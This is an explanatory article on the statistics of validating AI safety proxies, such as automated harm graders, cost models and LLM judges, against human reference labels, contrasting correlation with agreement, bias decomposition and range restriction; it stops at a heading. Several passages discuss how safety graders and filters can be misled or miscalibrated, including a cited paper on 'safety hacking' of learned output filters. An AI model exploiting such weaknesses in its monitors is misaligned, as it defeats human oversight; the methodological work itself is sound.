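# Correlation versus agreement when comparing a safety proxy to the true outcome

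## What a safety proxy is, and what it means for it to agree with the outcome

A safety proxy is a score that people use in place of a safety outcome that is expensive, slow or dangerous to measure. For example, a company that wants to know how much harm its language model's answers could do might pay experts to read a few hundred answers but not a million, so it has another model rate them instead. Before relying on these ratings, the company has to compare them with a better measurement. A common way is to report the correlation between the two on a validation sample, which is a set of cases that have both the proxy score and the better measurement.

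Correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, while agreement is how close the paired numbers are to being equal. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, the medical statisticians Bland and Altman (1986) wrote that many studies comparing two clinical instruments wrongly offered a correlation coefficient as an indicator of agreement.

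### Proxy, reference and true outcome

The true outcome is the harm, or the broken constraint, that the proxy should track. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) formalizes this for systems that filter a language model's outputs. An unknown function classifies every output as truly safe or truly unsafe. The system cannot evaluate that function, so it uses a learned score between 0 and 1 and accepts any output whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

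Automated harm graders serve as safety proxies in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 35 used a language model as the judge, 39 used a ready-made classifier and 13 used human annotation (many combined several methods). The model is only one part of such a grader. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the measuring instrument as the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold, and holds that a validation applies to that combination.

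Other proxies are used during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model on crowdworkers' judgments of harm, with a score of zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost score under a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adapts this method to trade off reward and cost while the language model generates its answers, without changing the model itself.

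A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, is an example of a safety proxy. It uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, as a percentage of what it could carry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) describes the device as a quick, non-invasive alternative to drawing blood from an artery and analysing it.

That blood analysis is the reference, which is the measurement a validation study compares the proxy with. It is a strong reference for oximeters, and an FDA panel document calls it the gold standard. Harm graders have nothing comparable. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated evaluators with labels that one of the researchers gave to 1,040 model responses, and they describe those labels as "one explicit reference rather than as ground truth". Their caution is justified, because the written criterion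 behind the labels already contains choices about what harm is. A response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it supplied steps, even steps that would not work, whereas fake news counted only if it could plausibly do damage. The labels also depend on what the annotator can check. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

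A human rating used as the reference may itself stand in for the real harm. The proxy can then differ from the reference, and the reference from the true outcome, but a validation study measures only the first difference. A human rater who disagrees with a grader may be wrong, and one who agrees may have been fooled by the same fabrication. Bland and Altman faced the same problem with blood pressure and the volume of blood the heart pumps, where the true values remain unknown and a new method can only be compared with an established one. They distinguished this kind of comparison from calibration in the strict sense, in which an instrument measures known quantities.

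### Ranking cases, reading off an amount, acting at a threshold

People use proxy scores in three ways, and a score can be good enough for one use but not another. A safety team that has time to read only the worst hundred of ten thousand answers needs the scores only to put the answers in the right order. If the grader gave every answer half its correct score, the team would still read the same hundred.

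To report that average harm has fallen by ten points, the team needs proxy scores that match the outcome's values as well as their order, so a score of 30 has to mean 30 on the outcome's scale. If the proxy's scores were half the true values, the ten-point fall would look like five.

A proxy used to make decisions at a threshold also has to put each case on the correct side of it. For example, a filter that blocks every answer scoring above 50 will block a dreadful answer whether it scores 80 or 95, but a small error at 49 can change whether an answer is blocked.

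Medical statistics has names for these properties. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use "discrimination" for giving higher scores to patients with the disease than to those without it, "calibration" for the match between predicted probabilities and observed proportions, and "classification" for sorting patients correctly at a decision threshold. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that removes a cancer. If all of the model's probabilities were divided by 100, the order of the patients would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below 10%, and doctors following the threshold would advise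 against the surgery she needs.

The division by 100 is a thought experiment, but real graders show a milder form of the problem. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) grade answers to questions about pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The models often gave a score near 3 to answers that a human had scored 1, and they scored the best answers too low, so the grades bunched towards the middle. Some bunching is unavoidable, because a grader that makes mistakes can only score a 1 too high and a 5 too low, but a two-point error is half the width of the scale. The models also ranked answers less well than the title suggests. On this benchmark, their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and they matched the human's exact score about a third of the time.

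The choice of threshold can change a result even when the scores stay the same. Wan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if one grader scored it 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave a success rate of 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some earlier papers do, the rate for the same responses and grades was 1.3%.

Some proxies give an ordering but no amounts. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained a safety score only on comparisons of which of two short stretches of behaviour was safer. The comparisons didn't show how safe either stretch was, so the researchers had to set the threshold with 200 separate labels. *Dear Algo* makes the general point that a correlation calibrates neither a numeric score nor a new operating point (the threshold in use).

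### Constant bias, proportional bias and random error

A proxy agrees with the outcome when the two differ little in each case. That difference has parts that behave differently, so it helps to separate them.

Constant bias is the same at every level of severity. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a paper on medical prediction models, gives the example of a hospital that replaces its blood glucose monitor with another maker's, which may shift all readings by a fixed amount. Proportional bias grows or shrinks with the level being measured. *Advances in field-effect biosensors towards point-of-use* defines it as a deviation by a consistent percentage, and constant bias as a deviation by a consistent amount. Random error is the remaining scatter, such as the slightly different weights a person reads when stepping on the same scale several times.

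Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, put all of this into one equation. They had in mind clinical trials that record a substitute because the best measurement costs too much, takes too long or raises ethical objections, such as a questionnaire about food in place of a laboratory measure of energy intake. If Y is the true value and Y* the recorded one, then

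Y* = θ₀ + θ₁Y + e

where θ₀ is a fixed amount, θ₁ a multiplier, and e a random error that averages zero and has no connection with Y. Systematic error is absent only when θ₀ is 0 and θ₁ is 1. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* uses an equation of the same form to compare a new laboratory analyser with an old one.

An invented harm grader puts numbers on the equation. Suppose that every answer a language model gives has a true harm T, and that across all answers T has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 (the standard deviation is a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean). The grader's score, the proxy P, follows the rule

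P = 5 + 0.6T + error

where the error averages zero, has a standard deviation of 4 and is independent of T. The 5 is the constant bias. The 0.6 produces the proportional bias: each further point of true harm adds only 0.6 of a point to the score, which leaves a shortfall of 0.4T. The mean score is 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 29. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.6² × 20² + 4² = 160, so the standard deviation of P is 12.65. Six answers might look like this:

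| Answer | True harm T | 5 + 0.6T | Random error | Proxy P | P − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | +2 | 13 | +3 |
| B | 25 | 20 | −5 | 15 | −10 |
| C | 40 | 29 | +4 | 33 | −7 |
| D | 45 | 32 | −3 | 29 | −16 |
| E | 60 | 41 | +1 | 42 | −18 |
| F | 80 | 53 | −2 | 51 | −29 |

The score for answer F is 29 points too low, because the constant bias adds 5 points, the proportional bias subtracts 0.4 × 80 = 32, and random error subtracts 2. For the nearly harmless answer A, the proportional bias subtracts only 4 points, while the constant bias adds 5 and random error adds 2, so the score is 3 points too high. In a real study, the column for true harm in this invented case would instead hold a reference measurement, which has errors of its own.

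### Pearson correlation, rank correlation and AUROC

The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely paired values follow some straight line, whatever its slope and height. Its formula is

r = cov(P, T) / (SD(P) × SD(T))

where SD is the standard deviation and cov the covariance. To get the covariance, take each case's distance from the mean of P, multiply it by the same case's distance from the mean of T, and average the products over all cases. High scores that go with high harm, and low scores with low harm, make it positive. Division by the two standard deviations removes the units and confines r to the range from −1 to 1. It is 1 when all the points lie on one rising line, −1 when they lie on one falling line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. For the invented grader the covariance is 0.6 × 20² = 240, so r = 240 / (12.65 × 20) = 0.95.

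Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, not their sizes. Spearman's rho is r computed on the values' ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on). Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of cases that the two measurements put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are in opposite orders, as *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains. The six answers in the table form 15 pairs, and the grader reverses only one, scoring C above D although D is slightly more harmful. Tau is therefore 14/15 − 1/15 = 0.87, and rho is 0.94.

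Often the reference only labels each case harmful or harmless. The usual measure of ranking is then the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose an expert calls D, E and F harmful and the other three answers harmless. The harmful answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 when Van Calster and colleagues computed it for 894 women with ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure unchanged.

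## What algebra shows: a high correlation can hide bias and a wrong scale

Like the AUROC in the ADNEX example, the Pearson correlation does not change when every score is divided by 100. A few lines of algebra show which errors these two measures leave out and how large those errors can be.

### Changes that leave r and the ranking as they were

Suppose that each proxy score P becomes P′ = c + kP, where k is positive. The mean becomes c + k × mean(P), so subtracting the mean from a score removes c, and every case now lies k times as far from the mean as before. This multiplies both the covariance with T and the standard deviation of the scores by k:

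r(P′, T) = k × cov(P, T) / (k × SD(P) × SD(T)) = r(P, T)

The same steps work if T changes instead, and a negative k would only reverse the sign of r. The invented harm grader therefore has a correlation of 0.95 with true harm whether its scores are left unchanged, raised by 30, or divided by 10. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) simulated two measurements of each of 100 true values by adding independent random errors. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.86, and it was still 0.86 after they added 2.0 to every measurement in one set.

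The proof applies to scores that already include random error. If the grader added 0.3 points per point of true harm instead of 0.6, and its random error still had a standard deviation of 4, r would fall to 0.83. The grader would be less sensitive to harm, so the error would be larger relative to the part of the score that depends on harm.

Rank correlation and AUROC stay the same under an even wider range of changes. Applying any strictly increasing function g, straight or curved, keeps the scores in the same order and preserves ties. Kendall's tau and AUROC depend only on how pairs of scores compare, and Spearman's rho depends only on ranks, so none of them changes. Pearson's r usually does change when g is curved, because it measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

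The proof requires the function to be strictly increasing, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes in its version. A function that gives different inputs the same output creates ties, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. In the earlier table, rounding all scores to the nearest ten gives 30 to both C and D, the two answers that the grader had put in the wrong order. This raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94, even though rounding only removes information.

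*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a robot's model has forgotten certain training demonstrations by comparing it with a model retrained without them. Two edited models had errors on those demonstrations of 0.84 and 1.59 times the reference level, but the rank statistic could not distinguish either model from the reference.

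*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows how much a change of scale can matter when the ranking hardly changes. A language model worked through tasks from Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents, and stated its confidence of success at each step. The stated confidences clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Recalibrating them by fitting a curve to the actual outcomes changed the AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the log score by 5.67 nats (the unit of this score). The log score depends on the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The raw confidences scored 5.66 nats worse than a forecast that gave every task the average success rate. The recalibrated ones scored only 0.008 nats better than that forecast, so although recalibration corrected the scale, the confidences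 still gave almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

### Splitting the squared difference into three parts

To find out how much of a proxy's error r reflects, start with the mean squared difference between proxy and outcome, which is the average of (P − T)² over all cases. The average square of any quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance. For the difference P − T, the mean is mean(P) − mean(T), and the variance is

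SD(P)² + SD(T)² − 2r × SD(P) × SD(T)

Adding and subtracting 2 × SD(P) × SD(T) turns the first two terms into a square:

(SD(P) − SD(T))² + 2 × SD(P) × SD(T) × (1 − r)

The whole mean squared difference is therefore

(mean(P) − mean(T))² + (SD(P) − SD(T))² + 2 × SD(P) × SD(T) × (1 − r)

The formula adds the squared mean bias, the squared difference in spread, and a term for imperfect correlation. It is exact for any two sets of numbers, whatever their distribution.

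For the invented grader, the means are 29 and 40, so the squared mean bias is 121. The standard deviations are 12.65 and 20, and their squared difference is 54. The correlation term is 2 × 12.65 × 20 × (1 − 0.949) = 26. The three terms sum to 201, or a typical error of about 14 points on a scale where true harm has a standard deviation of 20. Only 13% of the total comes from the term that contains r, and the other 87% comes from the mean bias and the difference in standard deviations, which r does not measure.

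The table compares this grader with some variants of it. True harm has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 throughout.

| Grader | r | Squared mean bias | Squared difference in SD | Correlation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.95 | 121 | 54 | 26 | 201 |
| Original scores plus 11 | 0.95 | 0 | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Original scores divided by 10 | 0.95 | 1,376 | 351 | 3 | 1,730 |
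| Original rule, with random error of SD 16 | 0.60 | 121 | 0 | 320 | 441 |
| Correct mean and SD, weak correlation | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 560 | 560 |

The top three graders have the same r, but their squared errors range from 80 to 1,730. For the grader whose scores are divided by 10, the correlation term shrinks because it is weighted by the standard deviation of the scores.

The grader with more random error shows a limit of the formula, because equal standard deviations do not rule out proportional bias. This grader still adds only 0.6 of a point per point of harm, the same proportional bias as the original. But the extra noise raises the standard deviation of its scores to exactly 20, which removes the difference in standard deviations.

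If we know the rule behind the scores, we can split the same total in other ways. The original grader's 201 is also the sum of 121 from the mean bias, 64 from the uneven response to harm (0.4² × 20²) and 16 from random error. In *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) split the error in river flow predictions at 1,021 US gauging stations in several ways and argued that each component should represent a distinct concept, such as season or variability.

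Researchers who test simulations against measurements have long recommended splitting the mean squared deviation in this way. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, applied the three terms above to comparisons from the literature. This identified the comparisons with the largest deviations, while correlation and regression tended to highlight those with the lowest correlation. Lin's concordance coefficient combines the same components into a single index by multiplying r by a factor that shrinks as the differences in mean and spread grow.

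The terms can also change separately during training. In *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict numbers, rewarding both low squared error and high correlation. On eight datasets, the correlation levelled off before the squared error stopped falling. This happens because a network can reduce its squared error by correcting the mean and spread of its predictions, without getting better at telling high cases from low ones. A developer who watches only the squared error of a harm grader could mistake these corrections for a better ability to recognise harm.

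### What a regression line adds, and which way to fit it

Regressing the proxy on true harm means finding the straight line that best predicts P from T. The line's slope and intercept provide information that r leaves out. For the invented grader, the slope is cov(P, T) / SD(T)² = 240 / 400 = 0.6, and the intercept is 29 − 0.6 × 40 = 5. The resulting line, P = 5 + 0.6T, recovers the constant bias and the multiplier that went into the scores.

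A safety team usually has the score and wants to know the harm, which calls for a regression of T on P. Its slope is cov(P, T) / SD(P)² = 240 / 160 = 1.5, and its intercept is 40 − 1.5 × 29 = −3.5. A score of 50 then predicts a harm of 71.5. Solving the first equation for T instead gives (50 − 5) / 0.6 = 75, which is too high on average because answers that score as high as 50 are more likely than not to have a positive random error. The two slopes multiply to r² (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), and the two lines coincide only when r is 1 or −1.

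The best argument for reporting r is that it indicates how good a proxy could become after a correction. Once the team has replaced each score with its prediction 1.5P − 3.5, the mean squared error falls from 201 to SD(T)² × (1 − r²) = 400 × 0.1 = 40, and no other straight-line correction gives a lower error. This improvement depends on having paired data to fit the correction and on the relation staying the same in use. Even then, a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 6.3 points, almost a third of the standard deviation of true harm.

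In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) use this difference between repairable and irreparable errors in software for checking proxies at Meta. If a proxy has a steady bias, the software subtracts the average difference. If the proxy's probabilities are off, the software fits an increasing curve that maps them to observed frequencies. Darmon and colleagues found no such correction for a proxy that ranks cases badly, and they recommend retraining or replacing it.

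Regression can mislead when the reference has random errors. Bland and Altman fitted lines to their unbiased simulated measurements, X and Y. The slope was 0.84 when predicting Y from X and 0.89 when predicting X from Y. Both were significantly below 1 because random error in the measurement on the horizontal axis flattens the line. The same would happen in the invented example if human ratings replaced true harm. If the ratings were right on average but had a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the slope of the grader's scores against them would be 240 / 500 = 0.48, and the proportional bias would look worse than it is.

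Published studies have misread such slopes. Bland and Altman cite a comparison of two ways to measure body fat, in which the reference method equalled 3.30 plus 0.85 times the reading from a scanner. Other researchers had concluded that the scanner underestimated fat in the leanest women and overestimated it in the fattest. Bland and Altman reject this because two unbiased methods would also produce an intercept above zero and a slope below one. They recommend regression when the two methods use different units. The regression predicts the old measurement from the new one, with an interval that shows how far individual cases may lie from the prediction. A grader that scores from 1 to 5 needs this kind of regression if the outcome is in different units, such as a percentage.

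### Matching averages with a weak correlation

A proxy can also have the right average and still score individual cases badly. If the true harm values were shuffled and assigned to the answers at random, the mean and standard deviation of the scores would match the true ones exactly. But r would be about 0, and the mean squared error would be about 800, four times that of the biased grader.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, found a milder form of this in relevance ratings. Their tool searches benchmarks (standard tests for language models) for questions relevant to a use that someone describes, such as studying for an exam. Ten practitioners of language technology and a language model judged whether the questions were relevant, with three practitioners judging each question. A relevant question counted as 1, a partly relevant one as 0.5 and an irrelevant one as 0.

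| Kind of use | Mean human rating | Mean automatic rating | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Novel uses suggested by practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Topics | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Uses that already have a dedicated benchmark | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

For applications, novel uses and topics, the means differ by at most 0.04, but the rank correlations range from 0.50 down to 0.15. The automatic ratings for these groups are reliable for estimating the average relevance of the questions, but much less useful for picking out the most relevant ones. The uses with a dedicated benchmark have the largest gap between means, 0.30, yet a higher correlation than three of the other groups, so a small bias and a strong correlation need not occur together.

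The weak correlations are partly due to the human ratings and the choice of items. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly to moderately, and no automatic rating can correlate strongly with inconsistent labels. The human ratings for topics averaged 0.96, which leaves little variation for any automatic rating to predict. Diddee and colleagues also chose the topics, skills and applications for this check from those with the highest automatic scores.

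How much a weak correlation matters depends on the use. A financial risk team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affected losses from customers who do not pay. Those losses take at least 60 days to become known, so the team used a model's immediate predictions instead. For individual cases, the correlation between predictions and outcomes failed the checks that Darmon and colleagues apply. The predictions did better when averaged over groups. Across 27 test versions in 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had the same direction 23 times, and the slope between them was 0.98 (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality). The company now uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive or negative, but not to measure its size. Similarly, a harm grader with large but balanced errors might show whether a new model is safer on average, yet be a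 poor way to choose which answers to block.

### Validating against a stand-in for the outcome

The calculations so far have used the true outcome T, but a validation study usually has only a reference R, such as human ratings. The grader can correlate with the ratings, and the ratings with real harm, without the grader correlating with real harm.

Write a for r(P, R) and b for r(R, T), and rescale all three variables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which changes none of the correlations. Each of P and T then consists of a part that follows R in a straight line and a remainder:

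P = aR + √(1 − a²) × U

T = bR + √(1 − b²) × V

Here U is whatever the grader's scores contain that the human ratings do not account for, and V is whatever true harm contains that the ratings miss. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with R. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

r(P, T) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × r(U, V)

The validation study does not determine r(U, V), which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The correlation between proxy and outcome can therefore lie anywhere from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). This range is −0.02 to 1 if a and b are both 0.7, and 0.62 to 1 if both are 0.9.

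*The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues, 2009) credits the formula to Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001). It points out that two positive correlations, a and b, guarantee a positive third one only if a² + b² is more than 1. If the two are equal, each must exceed 0.707, which is rare in fields such as education. In the paper's example from real film data, longer films tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.32) and newer films tended to be longer (0.51), but newer films tended to have lower ratings (−0.15).

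For a harm grader, the sign of r(U, V) depends on where the grader and the human raters go wrong. Suppose some answers contain impressive but invented technical detail. Human raters overestimate the harm of these answers, and the grader scores them higher still. On these answers U is positive and V is negative, which pushes the grader's correlation with true harm below ab. If the grader instead recognized invented details that the raters missed, its correlation with true harm would be above ab, and the study would understate its quality.

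The product ab is a reasonable middle guess for the third correlation when nothing is known about U and V. *When is correlation transitive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proves that the third correlation averages ab if the variables are random directions in space with the given correlations. The guess is 0.49 when the two known correlations are both 0.7, and 0.09 when they are both 0.3.

If the grader's scores contain no information about harm beyond what is in the human ratings, the product is correct when average harm rises with the ratings in a straight line. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that without the straight-line condition, even the sign can be wrong. For example, suppose that equal numbers of answers have human ratings of 1, 2 and 3, that their true harm is 0, 40 and 20, and that the grader scores them 20,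 0 and 40. The ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with both the grader's scores and true harm. But the correlation between the grader's scores and true harm is −0.5, the lowest value that the formula allows.

A grader's high correlation with a stand-in is useful only to the extent that the stand-in tracks the true outcome. If the grader's correlation with the stand-in (a) is 0.95 and the stand-in's correlation with true harm (b) is 0.5, the grader's correlation with true harm could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.75. Validation studies report a but rarely b, because estimating b requires measuring the true outcome.

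The same problem arises with labels instead of numerical ratings. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proved that even a perfect AUROC against stand-in labels does not guarantee any minimum AUROC against the target behaviour. Such a guarantee requires a further assumption, for instance that the scores have nearly the same distribution under both sets of labels, both within positive cases and within negative cases.

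## How the choice of validation cases raises or lowers a correlation

Even when a study measures the true outcome without error, the correlation it reports depends on both the proxy and the cases in the validation sample, especially how much the outcome varies among them. So two teams can test the same grader, find the same errors and report very different values of r.

### The same errors in a narrower or wider sample

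The invented harm grader follows the rule P = 5 + 0.6T + error, and its random error has a standard deviation of 4. If true harm has a standard deviation of s in some sample, the covariance of P and T is 0.6s² and the variance of P is 0.36s² + 16, so

r = 0.6s² / (s × √(0.36s² + 16)) = 0.6s / √(0.36s² + 16)

The numerator of the last fraction is the spread in the scores that comes from harm, and the 16 is the variance of the random error. More varied cases increase the spread from harm but don't change the error variance. Mean harm is 40 in every sample in the table.

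| SD of true harm | r | Mean squared difference between P and T |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 141 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 153 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 201 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 281 |

The grader's correlation with true harm might be 0.60 when one team tests it on routine customer questions, where harm hardly varies, and 0.98 when another team mixes recipes with bomb-making instructions. The correlation is higher in the second sample even though the scores are further from true harm, because proportional bias causes larger errors at the extremes. Statisticians call the first team's problem range restriction. Bland and Altman illustrated it by splitting a set of lung-function readings at 500 litres per minute, which lowered the correlation in both parts.

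Rank correlations also depend on spread, because cases that lie far apart are easy to put in order. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalyzes rankings of 75 search systems entered in TREC 2024, an annual evaluation of search technology. Other researchers had ranked the systems once by human judgments of relevance and once by a language model's, and reported a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. When Clarke and Dietz dropped the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84. Among the top 20, it was 0.51.

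The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings disagree on about 150 of them. The 60 systems left after the cut form 1,770 pairs, and the rankings disagree on about 140. Tau fell because the cut removed about 1,000 pairs, nearly all of which the rankings had agreed on. Among the top 20 systems, the rankings disagree on about one pair in four, and these are the pairs that matter to anyone trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since human assessors had judged only 27 queries.

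A smaller sample does not always lower the correlation. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that writes the questions used to grade long reports. They compared its ranking of 59 report-writing systems with the ranking from human-written questions, then repeated the comparison with only the 12 entries that the competing teams had marked as top priority. Tau barely changed for their own method (0.734 to 0.748), fell for a rival (0.640 to 0.545) and rose for weaker versions of their method, in one case from 0.366 to 0.515. Selecting entries by a team's priorities need not narrow the range of quality, and it may remove near-duplicates that are hard to tell apart, which Li and colleagues suggest explains the rises. With 12 systems, though, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.03, so the rival's fall amounts to about three pairs.

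### Correcting for a narrow sample

A team that knows how much narrower its sample is than the population can estimate what r would be in the population. The fraction r² / (1 − r²) compares the variance in the scores that follows harm with the variance that does not. If harm has U times the standard deviation in the population that it has in the sample, the first variance is U² times as large and the second stays the same, so the whole fraction grows by U². Solving for the new correlation r′ gives

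r′ = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

For the narrowest sample in the table, r is 0.60 and U is 20/5 = 4. The formula gives 2.4 / √6.4 = 0.95, the value for the population.

In *On the Influence of Natural Selection on the Variability and Correlation of Organs* (1903), the statistician Karl Pearson worked out how selection changes correlations. Robert Thorndike applied the resulting formula to job testing in *Personnel Selection* (1949), and psychologists call it Thorndike's Case 2.

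The formula assumes that one straight line relates the scores to harm over the whole range. If a grader's scores stop rising at 50, a sample of mild answers would not show this, and the formula would give a high correlation across severe answers that the grader cannot tell apart. The formula also assumes that random error has the same variance at every level of harm, which is often untrue in practice.

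Finally, the cases must have been selected on a variable whose standard deviation the team knows in both the sample and the population. This requirement is hard to meet when the variable is true harm, because a team that could measure harm in a representative sample would not need the correction. Using the spread of the proxy scores instead is possible, since the grader can score every case, but in the example it makes the corrected correlation too low. The scores have a standard deviation of 5 in the narrow sample and 12.65 in the population, which gives a U of 2.53 and a corrected correlation of 0.88.

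A corrected correlation is accurate only if the correction matches how the cases got into the sample. Later critics of the correction in job testing found errors in both directions. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, argued that employers rarely select on the test score alone, and that Case 2 then corrects too little. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had corrected too much by applying large corrections to studies whose samples were hardly restricted. They estimated the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.31, compared with the previous standard figure of 0.51.

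### Labelling only what the proxy flags

The spread of the scores is the right one to use when the scores determined which cases received labels. This is common with safety filters, where a company may send only flagged answers to its experts and so have no expert labels for the rest.

Suppose experts label only the highest-scoring tenth of answers, and that harm and random error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. These answers' scores have a standard deviation of 5.2 instead of 12.65, and r falls from 0.95 to 0.78. Thorndike's formula, with U = 12.65/5.2, restores the 0.95.

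Labelling the truly most harmful tenth would also give a correlation of 0.78, but a regression of scores on harm would still find the line P = 5 + 0.6T, and with it the grader's constant bias and multiplier. When cases are selected by score, that regression would give a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.6, although the line for predicting harm from the score, T = 1.5P − 3.5, is preserved. Selecting by score also doubles the average gap between score and harm, from 11 points to 22, because the flagged answers are much more harmful than average.

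Thorndike described a case that shows how selecting on a proxy can lower its correlation with the outcome. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their test results. The composite test score correlated at 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but at only 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the later entry standard. If the Air Forces had trained only those 136, they might have abandoned a useful test.

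Labelling only the flagged answers can also hide a failure that no formula can correct. If a grader gives low scores to every harmful answer in some rare language, none of those answers reaches an expert. The correction assumes that the line fitted to the flagged answers continues below the threshold. The only way to check this is to label a random sample of unflagged answers.

### Adding extreme cases

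Many validation studies do the opposite and fill the sample with clear cases at both ends. The noisier grader from the previous section has random error with a standard deviation of 16, and its correlation with harm is 0.60 in the population. If a team tests it on 50 answers with a true harm of 0 and 50 with a true harm of 80, the standard deviation of harm is 40 and r rises to 0.83. The sample contains no answers of middling harm, so the team cannot tell from this result whether the grader puts those in the right order.

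*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) reports correlations for a two-group sample and for each group alone. Two people and three language models scored decisions about whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film or a disease. The sample contained 102 pairs of entries, 50 labelled as matches and 52 as non-matches. Over all pairs, the rank correlation between the human scores and each model's scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 among the non-matches and from 0.23 to 0.41 among the matches.

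The high overall correlation is weak evidence that the judges can rank cases within each group. If two groups are equal in size, and a judge separates them perfectly but orders the cases within each group at random, Spearman's rho is still 0.75 (assuming no ties). The low correlation for matches doesn't show that the judges scored them badly, because the human scores for matches averaged 9.8 out of 10, which left almost nothing to rank. Across all pairs, the model with the highest overall correlation differed from the human scores by an average of only 0.23 points. When nearly every label is the same, rank correlation is a poor measure of a grader, however close its scores are to the labels.

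Ravideshik and Kejriwal had suspected that judges tend to justify whatever decision they see. The weak correlation for matches fits that suspicion, but they do not count it as proof because the lack of spread would also weaken the correlation.

Contreras (2026) provides a more moderate case of enrichment in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He collected 2,500 answers from 25 language models. Three of the models formed a panel that rated the answers on five traits, including guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), but none rated models from its own developer. People rated 300 of the answers, chosen so that low, middle and high panel scores were all well represented. Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the human averages with the panel's. For guardedness, r was 0.63 when the panel's averages covered all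 2,500 answers and 0.78 when they covered only the 300 that people rated.

The wider range of scores is one possible reason for the change. Another is that people and the panel rated the same answers in the second comparison, which removes differences due to which answers each happened to see. The change also varied by trait, with r rising from 0.25 to 0.38 for deference but staying at 0.53 for verbosity.

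### Noisy labels

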